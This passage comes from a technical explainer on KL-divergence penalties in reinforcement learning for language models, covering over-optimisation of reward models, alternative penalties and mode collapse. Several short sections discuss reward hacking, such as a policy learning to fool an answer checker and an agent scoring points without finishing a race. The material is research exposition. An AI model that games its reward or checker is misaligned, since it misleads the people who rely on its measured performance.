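The penalty also grows with the length of the answer, because the divergence adds up over tokens. A drift of 0.01 nats per token comes to 0.24 nats for the 24-token continuations in Ziegler and colleagues' style experiments, but 10 nats for a 1,000-token answer. With the same β, the penalty is about 40 times as large for the longer answer.

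Even in a single set-up, β doesn't fix the amount of drift. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let the software adjust β after each batch:

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \beta_{\text{old}}\,(1 + 0.1\, e), \qquad e = \frac{D}{D_{\text{target}}} - 1$$

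Here D is the current divergence and e is the error as a share of the target. The software limits e to between −0.2 and 0.2. With a target of 6 nats and a current divergence of 9, the error is 0.5, which the limit cuts to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. If the divergence stayed that high, β would double in about 35 updates. When the divergence falls below the target, β shrinks and the policy is freer to move.

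The KL targets were 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for cheerful writing. At 6 nats, a typical answer is about 400 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, and at 10 nats about 22,000 times. A target doesn't depend on the scale of the reward, since β adjusts if the scores double. But someone still has to choose the target, and it depends on the length of the answers.

The more principled way to choose β is to train several policies with different values and compare the results. The reward model's scores are unsuitable for this comparison, because the best policy's average reward rises whenever β falls, as it does in the "Thimble" table. People can compare the policies instead, but this takes many judgements. Ziegler and colleagues collected 1,024 comparisons for each pair of models in their style experiments, with three labellers on each. Testing five values of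 β against a baseline to the same standard would take about 15,000 judgements.

A less demanding way to judge the policy is to score it with a second reward model that played no part in its training. In his lecture on over-optimisation, Lambert describes how Anthropic researchers split their preference data in half, trained one reward model on each half, and used only one of them to train the policy. If the score from that model keeps rising while the other model's score levels off, the policy has probably drifted too far. However, both reward models are trained on the same kind of data, so they can share its biases. Sweeps over the penalty's strength are much easier in RLVR where a program can check the answers to new problems, which is how Shah and colleagues compared their four values.

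According to Lambert, developers have mostly gone back to a small fixed β or, in many RLVR recipes, no KL penalty at all. TRL, a software library for this kind of training, once had an adaptive controller, but a later rewrite removed it. Another library, open-instruct, uses a fixed β of 0.05 and applies the penalty in the loss. The same β would give a different penalty in a program that subtracts K1 from the reward. Whatever β they choose, developers also monitor the KL divergence during training, because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model.

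## How well does the KL penalty work, and is it still needed?

The KL penalty reduces over-optimisation mainly by limiting how far training goes. It doesn't correct the reward model's mistakes, and stopping training earlier can have much the same effect. Many developers now omit the penalty when a program checks the answers, although doing so can make a model's outputs less varied and weaken it on harder problems.

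### Measuring over-optimisation

Researchers need a more trustworthy score to tell when a rising reward stops meaning better answers, but collecting that score from people at every stage of training is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a large reward model in place of people.

This "gold" model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. Gao and colleagues used it to choose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these comparisons. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell.

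They optimised with reinforcement learning, using PPO, and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the model. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000 answers.

Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that these formulas fitted the change in the gold score:

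$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. A larger a makes the initial gain faster, and a larger b makes over-optimisation start sooner. With invented values of a = 0.5 and b = 0.15, reinforcement learning would raise the gold score by 0.50 at 1 nat, by 1.29 at 25 nats and by 1.55 at its peak, near 106 nats. The gain would shrink to 1.01 by 400 nats and disappear at about 786 nats.

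Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable at short distances, because it implies an infinitely steep rise at the start.

Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. On average, half of any increase in the proxy score would then be real, so the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. A fall requires errors that get worse as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in those data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

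Reinforcement learning also needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. A KL divergence that is safe for one method may therefore be too high or needlessly low for another.

The experiment has limits as a model of RLHF. The gold model and the proxies shared a design, so they may have shared mistakes that people would have noticed. The experiment also leaves out cases where labellers prefer the worse answer.

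### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran almost all their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. In one set of experiments they varied the penalty's strength and found that policies at the same KL divergence from the initial policy had the same gold score, however strong the penalty was. The penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping training early would have.

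At the same KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score without measurably improving the gold score, so the proxy overstated the policy's quality by more than it did without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warned that these results might be sensitive to their training settings.

If the result holds more widely, it weakens the case for the penalty but doesn't remove it. Early stopping takes less compute, since the training code doesn't have to run a reference model on every answer. But it requires a check other than the proxy score to tell when the policy has passed its peak. A penalty limits in advance how far the policy moves from the reference model, although choosing its strength requires the same kind of check.

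DPO shows a similar pattern of over-optimisation, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) therefore measured how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length changed the win rate available at each KL divergence but didn't prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse, so a preference for long answers is only part of the problem.

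### Rare answers with enormous scores

On these curves, a policy that stays near its reference model is fairly safe. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this isn't true for every reward. They treated the reward as the sum of an answer's true value and an error, and examined how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Suppose that, under the reference model, the probability of an error of at least x is 1/x² in a heavy-tailed case and e^(−x) in a light-tailed case. A policy could raise its average score by about 10 points by making errors of 1,000 points once in 100 answers, or errors of 100,000 points once in 10,000 answers. The table shows the KL divergence this would require.

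| Size of error | Share of answers | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.082 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0013 | 10.0 |

With the light tail, the gain requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats either way. With the heavy tail, the required divergence falls towards zero as the errors become larger and rarer, so even a very strong penalty can't rule out such a policy. Nearly all its answers would be the same as the reference model's, and their average true value would be no better. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

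The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues thought it more likely that both the reward and the KL divergence would grow during training. More encouragingly, they also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the best policy's true value without limit.

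To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores on random tokens looked light-tailed, as did the larger model's scores on text from a chat model. The larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one they found in 1% of answers would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, but the sequence was so improbable that this would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence. This is good evidence against the worst case for these two models, but the search could cover only a tiny share of possible sequences.

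Light-tailed errors evidently didn't protect the policies that Gao and colleagues trained. Kwa and colleagues think this is because the reward model's errors depend on an answer's true quality. In their example, quality follows a bell curve and the reward model makes errors only on answers of roughly average quality. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Even so, the highest scores come from large errors on mediocre answers, so selecting for ever higher scores eventually brings quality back to the average.

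A reward with a fixed maximum rules out heavy tails. The usual RLVR reward of 0 or 1 has such a maximum, and developers can also clip a reward model's scores. But clipping can do harm when extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would learn to ignore huge losses if its reward were clipped.

### A stricter measure of drift

Another objection is that KL divergence increases too slowly when a policy moves to answers that the data barely cover. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argued this in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* about training on a fixed set of comparisons, which is how developers usually use DPO.

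In their analysis, the answers in those comparisons come from the reference model. If it gives one answer half the time and another once in a million, a sample of 20,000 answers will contain about 10,000 copies of the common one and probably none of the rare one. Any score for the rare answer is an extrapolation. To measure how much a policy relies on such answers, they average the ratio of its probabilities to the reference model's:

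$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Subtracting 1 gives the chi-squared divergence (some definitions also halve it). KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so very large ratios count for much less. The table compares the two measures for a reference model that splits evenly between "Pebble" and "Misty".

| New policy | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
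|---|---|---|
| "Pebble" 90%, "Misty" 10% | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Half its answers are a string with a reference probability of one in a million | 6.2 | 250,000 |

The KL divergence is about 17 times as large in the second row as in the first. The chi-squared divergence is nearly 400,000 times as large, so a chi-squared penalty that allowed the first change would almost certainly prevent the second.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues apply this idea through a small change to DPO. DPO treats β log w as an answer's reward, where w is the policy's probability for the answer divided by the reference model's. Their method, χPO, uses β(w + log w) instead, which combines the chi-squared and KL penalties. Suppose one answer should get a reward 10β higher than another whose probability stays the same as under the reference model. DPO would make the better answer about 22,000 times as likely as before, while χPO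 would make it about 9 times as likely.

They proved that χPO can compete with any policy whose answers the data cover well. Methods without this property may need data that cover every policy the model could learn, which is unrealistic. They also showed that adding a prediction loss on good answers to DPO doesn't give the same guarantee for realistic language models.

The theory gives good reason not to rely on KL divergence when data are scarce. However, a chi-squared penalty limits how much training raises the probability of a rare answer, whether the reward model has overrated that answer or it really is better than the usual ones. The proof also assumes that the Bradley-Terry rule describes people's choices, and the experiments compared χPO with DPO on only one summarisation task. New comparisons of the policy's own answers would show which rare answers are good, but they cost more to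 collect.

### When a program gives the reward

Developers have generally moved towards weaker penalties. DeepSeek's recipe for R1 kept a KL term, but Lambert reports that many RLVR recipes have none. The recipe for Olmo 3, a family of openly documented models, is one of these.

This makes sense if the check is reliable. A program that compares a final answer with the known solution makes few mistakes, and it stays accurate however far the policy moves from its starting point. The policy therefore has much less error to exploit than it would with a reward model, which can give a vague answer a high score.

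Programs can still reward the wrong thing. Kwa and colleagues recall a 2016 case in which an agent trained on a racing game scored highly without completing the course. The game counted points correctly, but points were a poor measure of finishing the race. Similarly, a program that checks only whether a kitten's name is a single word would accept "Carburettor".

The formula for the best policy shows when a KL penalty would help with this. Suppose the reference model fools a checker once in a million attempts and never solves the task properly. With a reward of 1 for passing, the best policy fools the checker in about 2% of its answers at β = 0.1 and in 99.8% at β = 0.05.

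Now suppose the reference model also solves the task properly half the time. The penalty preserves the reference model's ratio between equally rewarded answers, so the best policy gives 500,000 proper solutions for every answer that fools the checker, whatever the value of β. Without a penalty, the objective scores both kinds of answer equally. A KL penalty therefore offers useful protection on tasks the model can already do, but a weak one offers little on tasks where the model can succeed only by cheating.

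### What limits drift without a penalty?

PPO still restrains training when the KL penalty is removed. It compares the new policy with the recent copy that generated the answers, and gives no further credit once a token's probability has changed by more than a set proportion, often 20%. Gao and colleagues observed that this makes the policy move away from its starting point much more slowly. In their experiments, this restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, but they didn't know why.

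Clipping slows the policy's drift but does not limit how far it can eventually go. A token whose probability rose by 20% in each of 50 updates would end up about 9,100 times as likely, provided its probability started low enough. Developers therefore still have to decide when to stop training. This is easier in RLVR, because they can test the policy on new problems and stop when its accuracy falls.

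Some developers keep a penalty but periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. If the reward stays the same and training reaches the best policy in every round, the result after k rounds is

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{k\, r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is also the best policy for a single round with a KL penalty of strength β/k. Five rounds at β = 0.5 therefore have the same target as one round at β = 0.1. Resetting the reference lets the policy move further in gradual steps, but it doesn't make the reward more accurate.

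Training a new reward model in each round can do that, because people can judge the policy's current answers. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance into k such rounds would add b·d·log k to the final gold score. With the earlier value of b = 0.15 and d = 10, four rounds would add about 2.1 points. They didn't test this. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, and it must fail once the rounds become very short.

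The policy also tends to stay fairly close to its starting point because it learns from its own answers. Suppose a reference model answers a question correctly with probability p. The nearest policy that is always correct drops the wrong answers and keeps the relative probabilities of the correct ones. Its KL divergence from the reference is −log p, which is 0.69 nats if the reference model was right half the time and 2.3 nats if it was right one time in ten.

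*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proves that an ideal update moves the policy in this direction, because it multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. Fine-tuning on somebody else's answers has no such tendency and can pull the model towards answers it would almost never have given. Real updates are not ideal, because they rely on a limited number of samples and because making one answer more likely also affects others.

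### Accuracy and variety in a planning task

If a checked reward is reliable, a remaining reason to keep the penalty is to preserve a variety of correct answers. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied this in a setting simple enough to analyse mathematically. They trained a very small language model to find routes through a network of 100 points, first on example routes and then with a reward of 1 for any valid route and 0 otherwise.

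Without a KL penalty, the model's accuracy on the training tasks reached 100%. The researchers sampled 100 answers to each task and counted the different correct routes. This number kept falling, even after accuracy was perfect, until the model gave only one route per task. As variety disappeared, further training made the model worse on new tasks.

With a penalty, the model kept many routes but made more mistakes on the training tasks. A stronger penalty preserved more variety and lowered accuracy further. To explain this, Wang and colleagues proved that training can settle only where the probability q of each possible next step is either zero or satisfies

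$$q \;\propto\; q_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{p/\lambda}$$

Here q_ref is the step's probability before reinforcement learning, p is the probability that the step belongs to a valid route, and λ is the strength of the penalty. In a simple example, p is 1 for good steps and 0 for bad ones.

| Good steps before training | Good steps at λ = 0.5 | Good steps at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 92% | more than 99.9% |
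| 2% | 13% | 99.8% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the penalty preserves useful variety when the starting model is capable but can hold back a weak one. In the λ = 0.5 column, for example, the stronger starting model becomes fairly reliable, while the weaker one still fails most of the time. They suggest this difference explains why researchers disagree about whether the penalty helps.

The λ = 0.1 column suggests that a weak starting model may need only a weaker penalty, although real training could still be difficult if the model rarely samples a good step. Wang and colleagues' main experiments varied the penalty on a single starting model, so they didn't compare a capable model with a weak one. Their model was also tiny, and route-finding has a much clearer standard of success than most requests.

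The trade-off may also depend on the training algorithm. In the same task, Wang and colleagues tried Q-learning, which estimates the value of each possible next step. When they rewarded individual steps as well as reaching the destination, Q-learning matched the accuracy of the penalty-free method on training tasks, did better on new ones and kept a variety of routes. This result is promising, but developers rarely use Q-learning for language models.

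### Penalising drift only among correct answers

An ordinary KL penalty charges the policy for becoming more accurate, even if its correct answers stay as varied as before. Huang, Yan and colleagues therefore proposed a conditional KL penalty, which applies only to changes in the mix of correct answers:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^{+}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{+}\big)$$

The plus signs mean that each distribution includes only correct answers, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose a mathematics problem has two valid methods, A and B.

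| Policy | Method A | Method B | Wrong | Ordinary KL (nats) | Conditional KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Always correct, same mix | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0.92 | 0 |
| Always method A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.20 | 0.29 |

Most of the ordinary penalty in the last row comes from the gain in accuracy. The conditional penalty applies only to the loss of method B, so developers can make it strong enough to protect variety without discouraging correct answers.

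To apply it, the training code samples several answers to a problem and computes the log ratio between the policy and the reference model for each correct answer. It then subtracts the average of these log ratios from each one and multiplies the result by β to get the penalty. If three correct answers have log ratios of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.3, their penalties are 0.4β, 0.1β and −0.5β. The third answer, whose probability has grown least, therefore gets a bonus. This penalty does not apply to wrong answers.

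Huang, Yan and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, using competition mathematics problems. A conditional penalty of strength 1 preserved about as much variety among correct answers as an ordinary penalty of strength 0.3, and gave higher accuracy. They also measured pass@k on other problems after 20 passes through the training data. The model trained without a penalty did better on problems similar to the training set but collapsed on a much harder set. The conditional penalty did better than the ordinary one in these tests.

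These results suggest that removing the penalty can look harmless if developers test only on familiar problems. But they come from one small model and one training set, and the researchers list only one random seed, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

The method has no effect on a problem unless at least two sampled answers are correct, which excludes many of the hardest problems. It also doesn't distinguish proper solutions from ones that fool the checker. If the reference model produces both kinds, the conditional penalty discourages a shift towards cheating. But if the model only ever passes by cheating, the mix of rewarded answers can't change and the penalty is zero.

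### Does the need fall as models grow?

Segerie thought that larger models might remove the need for regularisation. The evidence is more favourable for larger reward models than for larger policies.

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a better gold score and gained less from training, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. The larger policy was no less prone to over-optimisation, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

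Larger reward models did help. For reinforcement learning, b fell steadily as the reward model grew, while a hardly changed. In the earlier example, reducing b from 0.15 to 0.12 would raise the peak gain from 1.55 to 2.85 and move the peak from about 106 to 563 nats. A developer with a better reward model could therefore use a weaker penalty and get more from training.

The amount of preference data also mattered. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times did not improve it.

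In DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so the effects of policy size and reward model size are harder to separate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length. This is consistent with larger models learning preferences more accurately, but it doesn't show that they don't need a limit on drift.

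The kind of reward seems to matter more than the size of the policy. A reliable program that checks answers can remove most of the errors that make over-optimisation possible, even for a small model, while a large policy trained on a flawed reward model still needs some limit, such as a KL penalty, early stopping or regular new comparisons. With checked rewards, the main reasons to keep a penalty are now to preserve variety and to limit over-optimisation on tasks where the check is easy to fool.

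## Why does reinforcement learning favour a few completions even with a KL penalty?

Reinforcement learning scores each answer separately, so a policy gains no extra reward for varying its answers to the same prompt. The KL penalty favours some variety, but at the strengths developers usually choose, a small gap in scores can outweigh it. Raters' preference for familiar text can widen these gaps. Training can also settle on one answer even when several score the same.

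### No reward for variety

Suppose a program gives a reward of 1 to any one-word name for the kitten. A policy that always answers "Pebble" has an average reward of 1, and so does one that chooses evenly among 50 such names. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that every policy that gives only correct answers is equally good by this measure.

Reward models rarely produce exact ties, so without a penalty the best policy usually gives a single answer.

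When answers earn the same reward, even a very weak KL penalty makes the best policy keep the reference model's odds between them. Dymetman shows that as the penalty's weight β approaches zero, the best policy approaches the reference model with its wrong answers removed. When β is exactly zero, a policy that always gives the same correct name scores just as well.

### Small score gaps become large probability gaps

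GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, used the formula for the best policy to compare any two answers:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

The first term on the right comes from the reference model and the second from the reward. Because the equation is in logarithms, adding to the reward gap multiplies the odds.

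Suppose the reference model gives two names equally often and their rewards are 1.0 and 0.9. The best policy favours the first name by about 2.7 to 1 at β = 0.1 and by about 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the odds exceed 10⁴³ to 1. Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of the same strength gives the same odds.

When one answer has a higher reward and the other is more likely under the reference model, β determines which one the trained model favours. In a simulation with 100 possible answers, GX-Chen and colleagues gave two groups of good answers rewards of 0.75 and 1.0. The reference model made an answer in the lower-scoring group about 6.7 times as likely as one in the other group. The formula predicts that the two become equally likely at β = 0.132, and in the simulation the favoured group changed between β = 0.15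 and β = 0.10. At β = 0.01, the higher-scoring answer would be about 10 billion times as likely as the other. A developer could choose β to make one pair of answers equally likely, but the same value would rarely do so for other pairs.

With equal rewards, the second term is zero, so the odds stay the same at every β. If one correct answer is 15 times as likely as another under the reference model, it is also 15 times as likely under the best policy, and lowering β doesn't change that ratio. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they want every good answer to have a high probability. However, the imbalance in this case comes from the reference model rather than from reinforcement learning.

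### Would forward KL help?

The usual penalty, reverse KL, averages the log ratio over the policy's own answers. Forward KL swaps the two distributions and averages over the reference model's answers. It becomes very large if the policy almost never gives an answer that the reference model gives often, so people often expect it to preserve variety.

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this expectation comes from a different problem, fitting a simple model to a complicated target. For example, a single bell curve can't match a target with two peaks. Minimising reverse KL tends to place the curve on one peak, while minimising forward KL stretches it across both. A flexible enough model can match both peaks with either measure.

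Using forward KL as a penalty on reward also gives a different best policy:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

Here Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. The formula applies when the reference model can produce at least one of the top-scoring answers. For the two names with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, it gives the odds in the last column.

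| β | Odds with reverse KL | Odds with forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 0.001 | more than 10⁴³ to 1 | 200 to 1 |

Forward KL favours the better name much less strongly in this example, but at β = 0.001 the policy still gives that name 99.5% of the time. When rewards are equal, forward KL also leaves the reference model's odds unchanged. Many developers may already have used forward KL by accident, because GRPO's usual estimate of the penalty has its gradient.

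### How a small majority takes over

Human disagreement can produce the score gaps that the penalty fails to offset. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, considered two answers, y and y′, where a share p of raters prefers y. The best policy is then

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(y') \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\,(1-p)^{1/\beta}$$

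At β = 0.1, this raises each share to the tenth power. If 60% of raters prefer "Pebble" and the reference model gives both names equally often, the odds of "Pebble" become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the policy answers "Pebble" about 98% of the time. The table shows how often the best policy would give the majority's choice.

| Raters who prefer "Pebble" | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
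| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | more than 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | more than 99.9999% |

According to Slocum and colleagues, developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1. But the table assumes that the reward is the raw Bradley-Terry score. If a developer halved all the scores and kept β at 0.1, a 60% majority would get 88% of the answers instead of 98%. The table's figures don't apply directly to Ziegler and colleagues' models because they rescaled the rewards. The figures do apply to DPO, which has the same best policy and no separate reward to rescale.

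The same thing happens with more than two answers if a single set of scores can describe people's choices. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which four proposals get 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the vote. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives all four equally often, the optimal model would choose the most popular proposal more than 99.99% of the time.

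This can make a model worse at solving problems as well as less representative. In another of their examples, 60% of preferred solutions to geometry problems use one technique and 40% use another. If a new problem needs the second technique, a policy that chose it 40% of the time would almost certainly try it at least once in ten attempts. At β = 0.1, the best policy would have only about a 16% chance of doing so.

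Slocum and colleagues also suggest that the policy would use one of two synonyms nearly all the time even if raters had no strong preference. The table supports this only for low values of β. A 51% preference for one synonym becomes only a 60% probability of using it at β = 0.1, and an exact tie leaves the reference model's odds unchanged.

Amplifying a majority can also be useful. If 70% of raters pick the true statement out of two, a model should give that statement every time, not 70% of the time. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge this and note that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in their main dataset, probably in large part because of random error. Amplification does harm when people really want different things, and a reward model that gives each answer a single score can't distinguish the two cases.

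### Raters' preference for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters also favour conventional text over equally good alternatives. They draw on psychological research showing that people tend to like what is familiar and to judge easily read text as more truthful. Leaving out a noise term, they write the reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

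The first term is the answer's true quality, and α is the strength of the bias. They use a base model as the reference because it gives conventional text a high probability. With this reward, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Any positive α raises the reference probabilities to a power γ above 1. Suppose "Pebble" and "Misty" are equally good answers, and the reference model gives "Pebble" 60% of the time and "Misty" 40%. With unbiased raters the split stays at 60/40, but it becomes 69/31 if γ is 2 and 88/12 if γ is 5. When α is positive, lowering β increases γ, so a weaker penalty reduces variety even among equally good answers.

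To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each answer for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 with those from another base model, GLM 4.5.

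This is good evidence that helpfulness ratings favour probable text, but answers matched on correctness can still differ in quality. Probable text may also be clearer or better organised, which a helpfulness rating should reward, so some of the measured bias may reflect real differences in quality.

The figure of 0.57 also can't be used directly in the formula for γ, because Zhang and colleagues measured log-likelihood per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. For 100-token answers, the equivalent α is about 0.0057. If the training reward had the same scale as the fitted one, γ would then be only 1.06 at β = 0.1. Even a γ this close to 1 can matter, because long answers differ so much in probability. If one of two 100-token answers has a log-likelihood 0.5 higher per token, the bias alone multiplies its odds relative to the other's by about 17.

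Collecting more comparisons wouldn't remove the bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that the bias would remain even in a perfectly estimated reward, because that reward would reproduce what raters chose.

### How training settles on one answer

All these results describe the best policy, but training may not reach it. In one experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, for a random integer that was either 1 or 2. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the model formatted it correctly. The best policy would have kept the starting model's odds, but all except one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving only one number. Most of these gave 1, which the starting model gave more often. The others must have settled on 2, though the best policy would have given it less often than 1.

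Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. A policy samples its more likely answers more often, so it also reinforces them more often. For a simple policy with a separate adjustable score for each answer, they proved that exact training without a penalty changes the odds between answers i and j at the rate

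$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Here p is an answer's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's average reward. Suppose a policy answers "Pebble" 50% of the time, "Misty" 30% and "Earl Grey" 20%, and one-word names earn a reward of 1 while others earn 0. The average reward is 0.8, so "Pebble" and "Misty" both have an advantage of 0.2. Multiplying each advantage by the answer's probability gives 0.10 for "Pebble" and 0.06 for "Misty", so the lead "Pebble" has over "Misty" grows.

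By the time "Earl Grey" has fallen to 1% under the equation, "Pebble" has reached 78% and "Misty" has dropped to 21%. A policy that only removed the wrong answer would have given "Pebble" 62.5% and "Misty" 37.5%.

Full collapse, which Sinha and colleagues call inevitable, would take unlimited training in this example, because both advantages shrink towards zero as the errors disappear, which slows the drift. If every possible answer earned the same reward, exact updates would not change the odds. The drift also depends on the update rule. The ideal update described by Huang, Yan and colleagues multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, which would keep the ratio between the good names at 5 to 3.

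In real training, chance in sampling can make the model favour a few completions even more. If a small batch contains several copies of "Pebble", one "Earl Grey" and no "Misty", only "Pebble" gets reinforced, and it is then more likely to dominate the next batch. Such sampling differences could explain why some of GX-Chen and colleagues' runs settled on the less likely number.

Sinha and colleagues also tested a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarded regions placed symmetrically. A policy trained with GRPO put most of its probability on one region, even with an entropy bonus. When they divided each reward by how often its outcome had appeared in the batch, the policy covered all four. Neither reward nor placement favoured any region, so this is good evidence that repeated reinforcement of common outcomes caused the collapse.

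Their theorem doesn't cover training with a KL penalty. They write that the penalty "merely opposes this pressure", which is fair when β is small. As "Misty" becomes rarer, the penalty favours it more strongly, but this affects training only when the policy samples the name. Once the probability of "Misty" has fallen to 0.1%, the name appears about once in 125 batches of eight answers.

The forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* also looks for the cause in the update rule. It proposes an alternative that gives each action a finite amount of reinforcement and stops updating once the predicted values are consistent with one another.

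### When a model can't represent the ideal spread

A model may also be too limited to give all the correct answers in the right proportions. Dymetman illustrates this with a policy that generates three tokens, each of which is 0, 1 or 2. An answer is correct if the first and last tokens match, as they do in 9 of the 27 possible sequences. But the policy generates the last token from the middle one alone, without access to the first.

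The starting model was correct about 35% of the time. After training at β = 0.2, the policy put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it could produce by repeating the previous token. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The ideal policy would have put about 49% of its probability on the six correct sequences other than 000, 111 and 222.

The model's limits, to which Dymetman attributes the collapse, explain only part of it. A policy of this kind can produce three different correct sequences and no incorrect ones, for example by always starting and ending with 0 and varying the middle token. The penalised objective is higher for such a mixture, in the reference model's proportions, than for 000 alone. The limits can therefore explain the fall from nine sequences to three, but the further fall to one must come from the path that training took.

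Another of his tests supports this. When he gave the policy access to both earlier tokens, so that it could represent the ideal spread, training still collapsed at low values of β. He computed every gradient exactly, so sampling noise did not cause the collapse.

More variety would also have led the restricted policy to make more mistakes. The version that best covered the ideal distribution was correct only about 39% of the time. Language models are far more flexible than this policy, but they face a similar difficulty. To match the ideal distribution, they have to choose early tokens in proportion to how many good answers each choice leaves open, and it is much easier to memorise one good answer.

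### Does the penalty prevent mode collapse?

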